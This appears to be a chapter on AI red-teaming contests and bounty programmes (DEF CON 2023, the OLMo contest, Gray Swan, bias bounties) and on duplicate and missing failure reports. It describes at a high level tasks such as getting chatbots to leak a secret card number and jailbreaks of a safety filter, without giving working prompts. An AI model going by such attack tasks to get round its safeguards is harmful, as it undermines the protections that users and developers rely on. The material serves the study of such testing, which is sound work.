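A much larger contest took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Players had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could, such as making a chatbot get a sum wrong or reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Judges awarded points for successful attempts, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. A large screen showed everyone in the room the current rankings, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*.

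The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 players, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. Those figures give an acceptance rate of 42.3%, but the slides report 45.39%. The organisers may have divided by about 5,953 submissions, perhaps leaving out some that nobody had graded, or they may have averaged the rates for the 21 tasks. At either rate, judges rejected more than half of the submissions.

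Players attempted some tasks far more often than others. They started 2,350 conversations on the credit card number task but only 191 on "overcorrection", in which they had to show a chatbot treating a minority group and a majority group inconsistently. An equal split would have given each task about 832.

The table compares conversations with the success rates ITPro Today reported and with what is known about points and difficulty. The difficulty ratings come from CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

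| What the chatbot had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted | Points or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a credit card number | 2,350 | over 50% | |
| Do a sum wrongly | 1,668 | 76% | |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% | Beginner |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% | Apparently 50 points |
| Make a false claim about political history | 741 | | 20 points |
| Excuse human rights abuses | 529 | 20% | |
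| Misstate US law | 435 | 45% | |
| Cause harm in one language but not in English | 414 | | Expert |
| Overcorrect for a minority group | 191 | 40% | |

The known point values don't explain this uneven attention. The 50-point task attracted 773 conversations and the 20-point task 741. Only 24% of submissions for the 50-point task succeeded, so a submission earned 12 points on average. Submissions for a 20-point task would earn the same average if 60% of them succeeded, so the extra points may have done little more than make up for the difficulty.

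Difficulty explains more of the tasks' popularity, because the two most popular tasks were also fairly easy, but it can't explain the least popular ones. Submissions about overcorrection succeeded twice as often as those about human rights abuses, yet players started little more than a third as many conversations about overcorrection. The instructions may have discouraged players. They know at once when they have obtained a credit card number, but to show overcorrection they have to obtain two answers, compare them and argue that the difference is unfair. If that is the reason, organisers could get more reports of subtle failures by writing clearer tasks, without paying more.

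The number of conversations is only a rough measure of interest, because a few persistent people can produce many conversations on a hard task. The success rates exclude everyone who gave up before submitting anything.

The wording of a task also determines which failures can earn points. According to CyberScoop, Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture non-profit in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The chatbot's answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Such an answer could badly mislead a student, but the political history task was to elicit false information, so a strict judge might have given no points for an omission.

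### Who won and who judged

Cody Ho, a Stanford student, won with 510 points and had 21 of his 24 submissions accepted. The runner-up had 19 of 21 accepted, and the third-placed player 18 of 27. The three together had 81% of their submissions accepted, compared with 42% for everyone else, so they did not win by submitting large numbers of weak claims. They averaged 20 to 24 points per accepted submission, much closer to the 20-point tasks than to the 50-point one.

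Persistence helped too. Ho entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The queue sometimes had more than 100 people, so repeat entrants needed plenty of free time as well as skill.

Some tasks were hard to judge. One player got a chatbot to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted as calling a group of people less valuable. Some thought the chatbot had only praised the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise and judge the contest, thought it had ranked people, because not everyone has the same chance of becoming a doctor.

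The organisers had expected grading to be difficult. At their trial at Howard University in July, one person could do the first check of a submission, but final grades needed more than one. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the group's founder, Sven Cattell, says he could not grade several entries because he lacked the right cultural background. It took about one grader for every five players to keep up.

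Cattell also suggests limiting the length of conversations on easier tasks. Participants who get 12 separate one-message attempts, instead of 12 messages in one conversation, have to try 12 different ideas and can't keep pressing the same one until the chatbot fails. The limit makes the game harder, but should give the organiser a wider range of failures for the same effort.

The contest's success rates do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because players were trying to cause failures and chose which conversations to submit. The models also differed greatly. According to the organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations don't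 identify the companies, so readers can't tell how many successes came from the weakest models.

### A contest that asked for evidence

In the 2023 contest, participants could win points for a single bad answer from a model. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that single examples can show people where to look but do not properly measure a model's performance. The 2024 contest therefore asked for reports backed by evidence and paid cash for those the judges accepted.

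*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in a separate safety filter. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a possible $10,000. Each report had to show that the model behaved in a way its public documentation, called a model card, did not allow for. Judges checked for this contradiction, and also whether the problem was important and supported by the evidence.

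One bad answer rarely meets that standard. For example, the model card stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If it refuses exactly 95%, the model card is correct, but someone who asks 20 such questions still has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Five bad answers out of 20 would be much better evidence that the model card is wrong, because the chance of getting five or more would be only about 0.3% if it were correct.

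This calculation assumes that the reporter didn't hide the questions that OLMo refused, which would have been difficult because the contest's software recorded every question and answer. It also assumes that the 20 questions are typical of toxic questions, but a contestant looking for failures has an incentive to choose untypical ones. The judges therefore had to decide whether a set of questions revealed a general weakness or had just been cleverly selected.

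Most people at a hacker convention had never written a report on an AI failure. They expected to show that an attack worked once, as they would with a software vulnerability, and were frustrated when the judges wanted more. During the first day, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure.

The $50 payments kept people interested but also brought in large numbers of single jailbreaks, which contestants could mass-produce. If, hypothetically, a single example took 10 minutes and a $500 systematic report took 10 hours, contestants would earn $300 an hour from examples and $50 an hour from reports. The organiser would have to pay $3,000 per report to match the hourly rate for examples. Instead, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. After that, anyone who found one had to demonstrate a more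 general failure and try for $500. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a small payment for single examples but limiting how freely organisers award it.

### How the two winners changed their approach

The organisers gave one grand prize for the best body of work and another for the best single report. Dustin Farley, who won the first, was fairly new to language models. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls submitting six reports on the first day, four of which earned $50. In their comments, the judges asked for the passage in the model card that each report contradicted and for a failure rate to compare with the published one.

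After the rule change, Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, but the judges asked for more data. Farley had avoided a programming tool that could automate large tests. A reviewer pointed out that learning it would take half a day, which Farley might otherwise spend arguing over a $50 claim. With more evidence, the report earned $500, as did a second report.

Farley received seven payments of $50, two of $500 and a $1,000 grand prize. The $2,350 total was almost a third of all the money paid out, and it matches the earnings of an unnamed "security engineer" in the organisers' paper, who is apparently Farley. McGregor and colleagues believe this contestant would have given up without the early $50 payments and would not have produced the better reports without the stricter rule. That is plausible, but it is the organisers' opinion of one person.

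Farley advises future contestants to submit anything unusual that they can reproduce, because "At worst, the judges will say no." This is sensible for contestants, who lose nothing if they are rejected, but judges spend time on every entry they reject.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single report, also started with a jailbreak and improved it after comments from the judges. In an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Shea-Blymyer describes being confused by the new $500 level and asking an organiser how it differed. The answer led Shea-Blymyer to look for gaps in the model card instead of ways around the safety filter.

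The model card did not mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer tested whether OLMo would give it. It did, and some of the advice was false. Shea-Blymyer's first report had eight prompts. The judges replied that it was close to earning the larger payment but needed 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The Allen Institute then changed the documentation to warn against using OLMo for legal advice. Several lawyers had already submitted court papers containing cases invented by other chatbots, so this kind of failure was causing harm outside the contest.

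Both winners credited conversations with the judges as well as the money. The contest simultaneously raised its standard, increased the reward and coached people, so it can't show which of these changes improved the reports. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without in-person help, which would be hard to provide in a large online programme.

### The work behind 200 reports

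Judging was a bigger burden than the prizes, which averaged $37 for each report submitted. CSET (2024) found that a team of judges had worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate the reports by hand. The judges used quick checks first and read a report in full only if it passed them. They returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the reports showed a single example of a known weakness.

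The judges needed specialist knowledge to grade reports in unfamiliar fields. They had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, for example, and found legal experts at the event to help with other claims. On the second day, they required all submissions to be in English because they had struggled to grade examples in Japanese and Korean. That made judging easier but excluded evidence of failures that happen only in other languages.

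A contest can pay for accurate reports about a system that nobody will use. The judges also found that the contest's version of OLMo had a more permissive connection to its safety filter than they expected, so some of the jailbreaks may have reflected the organisers' setup more than the model or the filter.

To reduce the judges' work, McGregor and colleagues propose a public leaderboard of reports. It would show contestants examples of successful and perhaps unsuccessful reports, and help them avoid reporting failures that someone has already described. Farley separately asked for a clear example report. Unlike the AI Incident Database's ranking of submitters, this leaderboard would draw attention to the reports. Contestants might copy the winning examples, though a rule against duplicates would limit that. The organisers also wanted a reputation system that could filter out people with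 a history of unreliable claims.

The security company Gray Swan (2025) later ran a much bigger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. It lasted a month and paid out $171,800. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. They succeeded 62,000 times, which is about 3% of attempts and less than $3 in prizes per success. The successes are useful evidence of how easily the models failed, but they don't represent 62,000 different problems, because there are only 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of 64 successes each.

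### Bounties for biased systems

Some contests have paid for evidence that an AI system treats people unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that a search in November 2024 found five such programmes, all run by organisations in the United States.

| Organiser | Year | Prize money | What entrants had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | $7,000 | Demonstrate harm from its photo-cropping software |
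| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | $16,000 | Build fair and accurate software for labelling faces |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $24,000 | Find discriminatory answers from a language model |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Varies by client | Find bias in a client's model, by invitation only |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | About $10,000 per contest | Varied between contests |

Twitter ran its contest after users had exposed racial bias in its image cropping and the company had published its own analysis. Entrants had a week to show something new. Four judges gave each type of harm a base score, then multiplied that score according to factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. About 30 people or teams entered, and five won prizes of up to $3,500.

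The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected to the multiplier for the number of people affected. In an invented example, a bias that does mild damage to a large group gets 10 points and a multiplier of 4, for a score of 40, while a bias that does serious damage to a small group gets 30 points and a multiplier of 1, for a score of 30. An entrant who wants to win will therefore look for mild harm to many people. The League gave transgender people as an example of a group whose problems such a rule could hide. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so nobody can check how much the multiplier mattered in practice.

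The contest's organisers reported entries about many biases besides race and gender, from people around the world, including some with no expertise in machine learning. But Twitter gave nothing to the users who had first noticed the problem, and it had already partly withdrawn the software. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but pointed out that image cropping was less important than the systems that select posts and adverts, which stayed closed to outsiders.

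The Department of Defense's contest required no coding. It paid $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000 to the top three entrants, and $250 to anyone who got through the qualifying stage. The $250 payments gave people with little chance of winning a reason to take part, and the remaining $8,000 in prize money was enough for 32 of them. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first place. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

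Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, tried to attract beginners by giving them their own prizes. In its first contest, beginners earned up to $800 for finding gaps in a set of test questions and writing new ones that produced harmful answers. Judges scored the number of harmful answers and the variety of the questions. Scoring variety gives people less reason to submit many versions of the same question, which they had an incentive to do under DEF CON's $50 payments.

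Even so, Kucenko and colleagues looked up the winners of that contest and found mostly technical backgrounds, such as engineering, data science and mathematics, with some technology policy. Humane Intelligence's second contest had no beginners' level and required entrants to build software that recognised extremist images. The third, about choosing sites for planting trees, included a prize for essays, and its winners had a wider range of backgrounds, including ecology and economics. The three contests differed in too many ways to prove that the essay prize widened the range, but a contest that requires code excludes people who can't write it.

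The Bias Buccaneers' contest and parts of Humane Intelligence's programme paid people to build better systems rather than report failures in existing ones, so there is even less evidence about reporting than the total of five programmes suggests. At the time of the survey, Twitter was the only company that had run a bias bounty for its own AI tool.

### When the supposed failure is a marking error

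A contest that pays for a model's mistakes needs someone to decide what the right answer was. If the marking is sometimes wrong, a contest that pays only for mistakes will collect correct answers that were marked wrong along with the real failures.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the marking key has the wrong answer for 5% of them. The model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, so it gets 95 wrong. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the key on the 50 badly marked questions, all 50 also look like failures. The contest then receives 145 apparent failures, of which 50, or 34%, are false.

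If e is the share of questions with a wrong key and a is the model's accuracy on the others, then

share of apparent failures that are false = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

The table shows how quickly the share grows as models improve.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | 1% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% |

When a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes but the number of bad questions stays the same, so false entries make up a larger share of the winners even if the marking is no worse. Chatbots often got sums wrong in 2023, and 76% of the submissions for DEF CON's arithmetic task succeeded. If organisers set the same task for a model that almost never got sums wrong, many of the winning entries could be badly written sums or judges' errors.

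The calculation slightly overstates the problem because it counts every failure on a question with a wrong key as false, although the model may have answered some of these questions incorrectly. If it is 90% accurate on them too, only 45 of the 145 apparent failures, or 31%, are correct answers marked wrong. The calculation also assumes that wrong keys are no more common among hard questions than easy ones. They may well be more common in a contest, because an entrant who writes an obscure question to defeat the model is also more likely to get the answer wrong.

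A second check helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer looks at every apparent failure, catches 80% of the wrong answer keys and never rejects a real failure. For the 90% accurate model, this leaves 10 false failures and 95 real ones, so about 10% are false. The 99% accurate model also has 10 false failures left but only 9 or 10 real ones, so about half are still false.

*Beat the Machine* faced a version of this problem because it paid most for errors on pages where the filter was most confident. Suppose the filter is right about 99% of these pages and the judges misread 5% of them. A cheat who disputes 1,000 pages at random will win about 59 times, and about 84% of those wins will be judges' mistakes. An honest player reads each page first and disputes only those the filter seems to have got wrong. If the player also misreads 5% of pages, independently of the judges, only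 about 22% of the wins will be false.

The honest player's reading is therefore an extra check only if the player and the judge don't make the same mistakes, which they probably will on an ambiguous page. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that rewarded people for finding pictures that image-recognition models had misclassified. Its organisers wanted more difficult and ambiguous examples because ordinary test sets contain too few. Such examples help find a model's weaknesses, but people are also most likely to dispute their correct labels.

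A different payment rule could filter out many marking errors. Kucenko and colleagues summarise a proposal by Globus-Harris and others that requires an entrant to identify a group of cases a model handles badly and supply a better model for that group. The organiser tests the new model on data the entrant has not seen. Entrants would earn little from scattered marking errors, because nobody could predict where the next one would be. They could still earn money from a consistent error, for example if the people who labelled the data had always misjudged one dialect.

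Under the proposal, payment can also depend on group size and the amount of improvement, which would bring back the Twitter contest's bias towards large groups. When 83 students tried the method in 36 teams, those who combined automated searches with their own study of the data did better than those who relied on the searches alone.

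## Duplicate reports

When a project attracts more reporters, it usually receives more reports of known failures. In Gray Swan's contest, for example, the 62,000 successful attacks averaged 64 for each combination of model and behaviour. A duplicate takes time to check, and under most bounty rules the reporter earns nothing for it. But duplicates contain useful information, including some that can help estimate how many failures remain unreported.

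### Why duplicates grow faster than discoveries

Suppose N people use a chatbot for a month, and each has the same chance, pᵢ, of finding and reporting failure i. If nobody knows what the others have reported, then

expected reports = N × Σ pᵢ

expected different failures reported = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N)

In the second formula, (1 − pᵢ)^N is the chance that all N people miss failure i, so 1 minus that is the chance that at least one person reports it.

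Suppose the chatbot has one easy failure, which each person has a 50% chance of reporting, and ten hard ones, each with a 1% chance.

| People | Reports | Different failures reported, out of 11 | Duplicates as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 100 | 60 | 7.3 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 11.0 | 98% |

Going from 10 people to 100 produces ten times as many reports but less than four times as many different failures. About 50 of the 60 reports from 100 people describe the easy failure. If each report takes 30 minutes to check, the 54 extra reports take 27 hours and reveal about five more failures, or five hours per additional failure. When going from 100 people to 1,000, the checking takes about 74 hours per additional failure. These estimates are probably too high, because a checker may recognise the fiftieth report of the same failure in seconds.

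Real bounty programmes seem to do better than this. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* compared 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that those with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many rewarded bugs. But it compared different programmes rather than one programme as it grew, and a company with a large product probably has both more bugs and more people looking for them.

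The model also leaves out differences between people. The same study found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in a programme falls quickly with each one they find, and it recommends recruiting new people over keeping successful ones. A newcomer with unusual skills may have a good chance of finding a failure that others would struggle to find.

### When reporters use the same tools

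Reporters who use the same tool are more likely to find the same flaws. If 100 people run the same scanner and each reports the same three flaws, the project receives 300 reports of three flaws. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that bounty hunters who all use the same AI models will have the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which depends on human researchers, so this conclusion suits the company's interests.

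In 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, saw two people report the same bug every day. Willy Tarreau, one of the maintainers, said this had "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier but 5 to 10 a day in 2026, and that most of the recent ones were correct.

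In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to the kernel's documentation, as reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

The Linux security mailing list was private, so reporters could not see what others had already sent. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports that the project now treats bugs found with AI as public and asks people to send them directly to the relevant maintainers. This gives attackers more information, but if many people can find a bug with the same tool, attackers probably can too.

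### Paying only the first reporter

Bounty programmes have good reasons to pay only the first person to report a flaw. They need to learn about it only once, and if they paid for every report, a finder could tell friends about the flaw so that each of them could claim the reward too.

The rule also gives people a reason to look for less obvious failures. In the example with 100 people, about 50 report the easy failure, so if they are all equally fast, each has a 2% chance of being first. Someone who reports a hard failure has a 63% chance, because few others find it. If the programme pays $500 for each failure, a report of the easy one earns $10 on average, while a report of a hard one earns about $317.

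Once someone has found a flaw, though, the rule rewards speed. Suppose a researcher could earn $1,000 by reporting a flaw today but would need three more days to establish which versions it affects. If there is a 10% chance each day that someone else reports it, the researcher has only a 73% chance of being first after three days. Waiting to write the fuller report makes financial sense only if it would raise the payment by at least 37%.

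*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) also notes that the race to be first often produces reports without essential details. A later report may be more useful to the company but still counts as a duplicate. In ordinary bug tracking, by contrast, developers encourage other people to reproduce a bug and add what they find.

One maintainer interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) had received several reports of the same vulnerability, some much more detailed than others. The bounty goes to the first valid report a maintainer reviews, which one interviewee considered unfair to whoever wrote a better one. Maintainers ranked duplicates low among their problems, although some found them frustrating. Duplicates are a much bigger problem for bounty hunters, presumably because they lose the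 payment.

A hunter can spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Many therefore hurry to new programmes, where fewer people have already looked. *Given Enough Eyeballs* estimates that each programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Paying only the first reporter may therefore draw attention away from older products, even though hard-to-find flaws remain in them.

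### How common duplicates are

Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) classed 39.5% of submissions to public programmes as duplicates, and 32.1% of submissions to invitation-only ones. In the public programmes, 18% of submissions were valid and new, or about one for every two duplicates. Totals in eWeek's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* imply that 33% of the submissions Bugcrowd received in the year to March 2016 were duplicates.

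Web browsers have lower duplicate rates. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) found that 15.4% of 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, were duplicates, as were 20.8% of 6,066 for Firefox. These figures are not directly comparable with Bugcrowd's, because they include reports from the browsers' own staff and leave out invalid reports and repeats by the same person.

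The rediscovery rate, a separate measure, is the share of flaws that at least two people find independently. Suppose people report nine flaws once each and a tenth flaw 11 times. Ten of the 20 reports are duplicates, so the duplicate rate is 50%, but the rediscovery rate is 10%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) calculates rediscovery rates for four pieces of software. It includes only high- and critical-severity flaws, except for the encryption library OpenSSL, where it also includes medium-severity ones.

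| Software | Period | Flaws | Share reported by at least two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public. Project records can also miss rediscoveries. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Rediscoveries also go uncounted when a company's own staff find and fix a flaw without recording it.

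Less severe flaws may attract more duplicates. In figures Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe category, but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two. Rates that cover only serious flaws could therefore underestimate duplication in a programme that accepts flaws of any severity.

Herr and colleagues also summarise a study by Ablon and Bogart at the RAND Corporation, which found that outsiders publicly rediscovered only 5.76% of vulnerabilities in a year. That study used a small private collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Flaws that have stayed secret may be harder to find than those in a public bug tracker, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

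The rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are looking and for how long. Chromium's stable releases, which most people use, had 1,297 outside reporters, compared with 198 for its development releases. Flaws in the stable releases also took an average of 81 days to fix, compared with 12 days for development releases. Stable releases therefore had more than six times as many reporters and more than six times as long for a second person to find each flaw, but their rediscovery rate was only twice as high (8.6% against 4.3%). Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, which means they have a lower pᵢ in the model.

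### What a second report can reveal

A second report of a software flaw may add little once an engineer has reproduced the flaw, but a second report of a chatbot's failure can be more useful, particularly if a checker could not reproduce the failure after the first report.

Suppose only 20% of reports that a checker cannot reproduce are genuine, and that a genuine failure has a 30% chance of attracting a matching report from a stranger within a month, compared with 1% for an invented one. A matching report would then raise the chance that the failure is genuine from 20% to 88%. This figure holds only if the second person has not seen the first report. Two people who ask the same language model to invent a failure could also produce similar stories.

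Duplicates can help a project decide what to fix first. If 50 people report one failure and one person reports another, the first probably affects more users, although it may just be easier to notice. With a security flaw, several independent reports also suggest that an attacker could find it. Herr and colleagues found that, for both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, so taking several months to fix a flaw is risky.

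Comparing similar reports can also show whether reviewers are consistent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analysed 9,942 public bounty reports from 316 programmes and found preliminary evidence that nearly identical reports could receive different verdicts. Reporters with better reputations did slightly better. A project that records its decisions on duplicates could check its own reviews for the same problem.

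### Estimating how many failures nobody has reported

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. A project can apply this method, called capture–recapture, to failures.

Suppose a company's staff and a group of volunteers separately test the same chatbot. The staff find 40 different failures, the volunteers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The volunteers have therefore found 12 of the staff's 40, or 30%. If they are equally good at finding all the other failures, their list also contains 30% of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

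estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different failures on each list, and m is the number on both. Together the two groups have found 58 different failures, so estimated coverage is 58%. The company could not make this estimate without the 12 duplicates.

The estimate is too low when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose two groups of ten people test a chatbot that has one easy failure and ten hard ones. Each group finds about 2.0 failures on average, and about 1.1 are on both lists, because both groups nearly always find the easy one. The formula estimates about 3.5 failures in total, although there are 11. The two groups together have found about 2.8, so the company would think they had found 80% of the failures when they had found only 26%.

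If both groups have the same chance, qᵢ, of finding failure i, the estimate is roughly

(Σ qᵢ)² ÷ Σ qᵢ²

This estimate equals the true total only if every failure is equally easy to find. Otherwise it is too low, because easy failures make up a disproportionate share of the matches. More testing reduces the error. With two groups of 100 people, the estimate in the example rises to 10.7 because each group now finds most of the hard failures too.

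The estimate can also be too high if the groups look for different things. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the types of vulnerability that browser staff and outside bounty hunters reported, so comparing their lists might produce too few matches. Matches would also be too few if volunteers could read the staff's reports and avoided repeating them. The public leaderboard of reports that McGregor and colleagues propose would therefore make the estimate less reliable. An organiser could keep the lists private during testing and publish them afterwards.

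### Incidents, reports and variants

The AI Incident Database keeps additional accounts of an event. In a 2025 paper, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in the database, or about four reports per incident. The extra accounts can confirm a claim or add details, although several news stories may rely on the same source.

When a similar event happens to someone else, editors can treat it as a variant if the system, cause and harm match. For example, if a translation tool makes the same offensive mistake for two users, the second case could be a variant of the first. Two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car might not be variants if one car braked unexpectedly on a motorway and the other misread a stop sign.

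If a chatbot gives the same harmful advice to 1,000 people and editors record 1,000 separate incidents, other incidents in the database would be hard to find. If they record only one, the database would not show how often the failure happens. Editors can preserve the count by grouping the cases as variants of one incident, but only if people keep reporting cases after the first.

The database's three rankings reward different kinds of work, and its own editor leads all of them. The ranking for new incidents rewards finding events not yet in the database. The one for reports added to existing incidents rewards further accounts of known events, which a bounty programme would usually refuse to pay for. The third counts all reports, so it gives people no reason to prefer a new event to an old one. None of the three is specifically for variants, even though those reports are the ones that show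 how often a failure recurs.

### When one person has to report the same flaw several times

Some duplicates come from a single reporter. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, each with its own form. In their survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Researchers told the team that they often had to enter much the same information on many forms to reach everyone affected.

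Judging by the survey's figures, someone who finds a security flaw in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and also wants to tell the CERT Coordination Center must complete 30 or 31 required fields across four forms. Many people will presumably stop after the first form. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so the other companies may never hear about the flaw.

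The reporting system FLARE-AI has six required fields, plus optional ones that bring the total to as many as 30. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be illegal. Otherwise, it adjusts the remaining questions to the type of flaw and suggests recipients based on the models the reporter names. The reporter chooses among them, and the system sends each chosen recipient a copy of the report in a standard, machine-readable format.

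Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing the system, and had security researchers test early versions using real flaws they had discovered. These testers found problems such as unclear terms and missing "unknown" options.

The system saves one person from repeating work, but it does not stop different people from reporting the same flaw. It could also make totals across organisations less reliable. If five recipients each count their copy of a report, anyone who adds up their figures will count one flaw five times unless the recipients can match the copies.

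## Which failures get reported

Fifty people may report the same AI failure while many other failures go unreported. A database built from press stories can record a failure only if someone outside the company can see it, a journalist covers it and a contributor submits the story. Rewarding people for submitting stories affects only the last of these conditions.

### How the filters combine

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 minor chatbot harms and 10 fatal car crashes in a year. Outsiders can see 50 of the chatbot harms, and journalists cover 5 of those. Outsiders can see all 10 crashes, and journalists cover 6. Contributors then submit every story.

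| | Minor chatbot harms | Fatal crashes | Crashes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Visible outside the company | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Covered by the press | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| Submitted to the database | 5 | 6 | 55% |

The filters multiply. Crashes are 20 times as likely as chatbot harms to be visible, and visible crashes are 6 times as likely to get press coverage. The ratio of crashes to chatbot harms therefore rises from 10/1,000 to

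10/1,000 × 20 × 6 × 1 = 6/5

The final 1 means that contributors are equally likely to submit either kind of story, and it is the only number that a reward for submissions can change. If contributors submit five of the six crash stories but only two of the five chatbot stories, crashes make up 71% of entries. A reward that brings in all the missing stories lowers that share to 55%, while one that brings in only the missing crash story raises it to 75%. A reward for submissions cannot bring in the other 995 chatbot harms, because nobody has written about them.

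Paying for first-hand reports would bypass journalists. If users reported a fifth of the 50 visible chatbot harms, the project would learn of 10, twice as many as through the press.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six steps. One easily overlooked step is recognising the harm as an AI failure. A person denied a loan may never learn that an algorithm made the decision.

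### What companies keep to themselves

Public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, but developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure nobody outside the company could have calculated. OpenAI had some 850 million weekly users by that December, so this share would be more than a million people a week.

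Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, explained in June 2026 that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from sharing such knowledge. A company that is sued may have to give its internal reports to the other side's lawyers, so the most useful kind of report, a frank account of what went wrong and why, is also the riskiest to write. The risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

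Companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record.

Governments could demand the information. They have long collected data on security vulnerabilities, but McGregor expects much more political resistance to collecting data that makes powerful companies easier to sue, and recommends starting with AI security incidents. A government that did so would also have a skewed record, with many attacks and few cases of AI giving bad advice. Mandatory reports may also stay private. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive from companies about serious incidents.

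McGregor's explanation comes from eight years of experience rather than a study of companies' decisions, but the available figures are consistent with it. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database has tried to record official responses from the companies involved. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that only 48 of the database's 962 incidents had any report tagged as a response. About 97% of those reports did not meet the database's definition of a response, often because they recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians.

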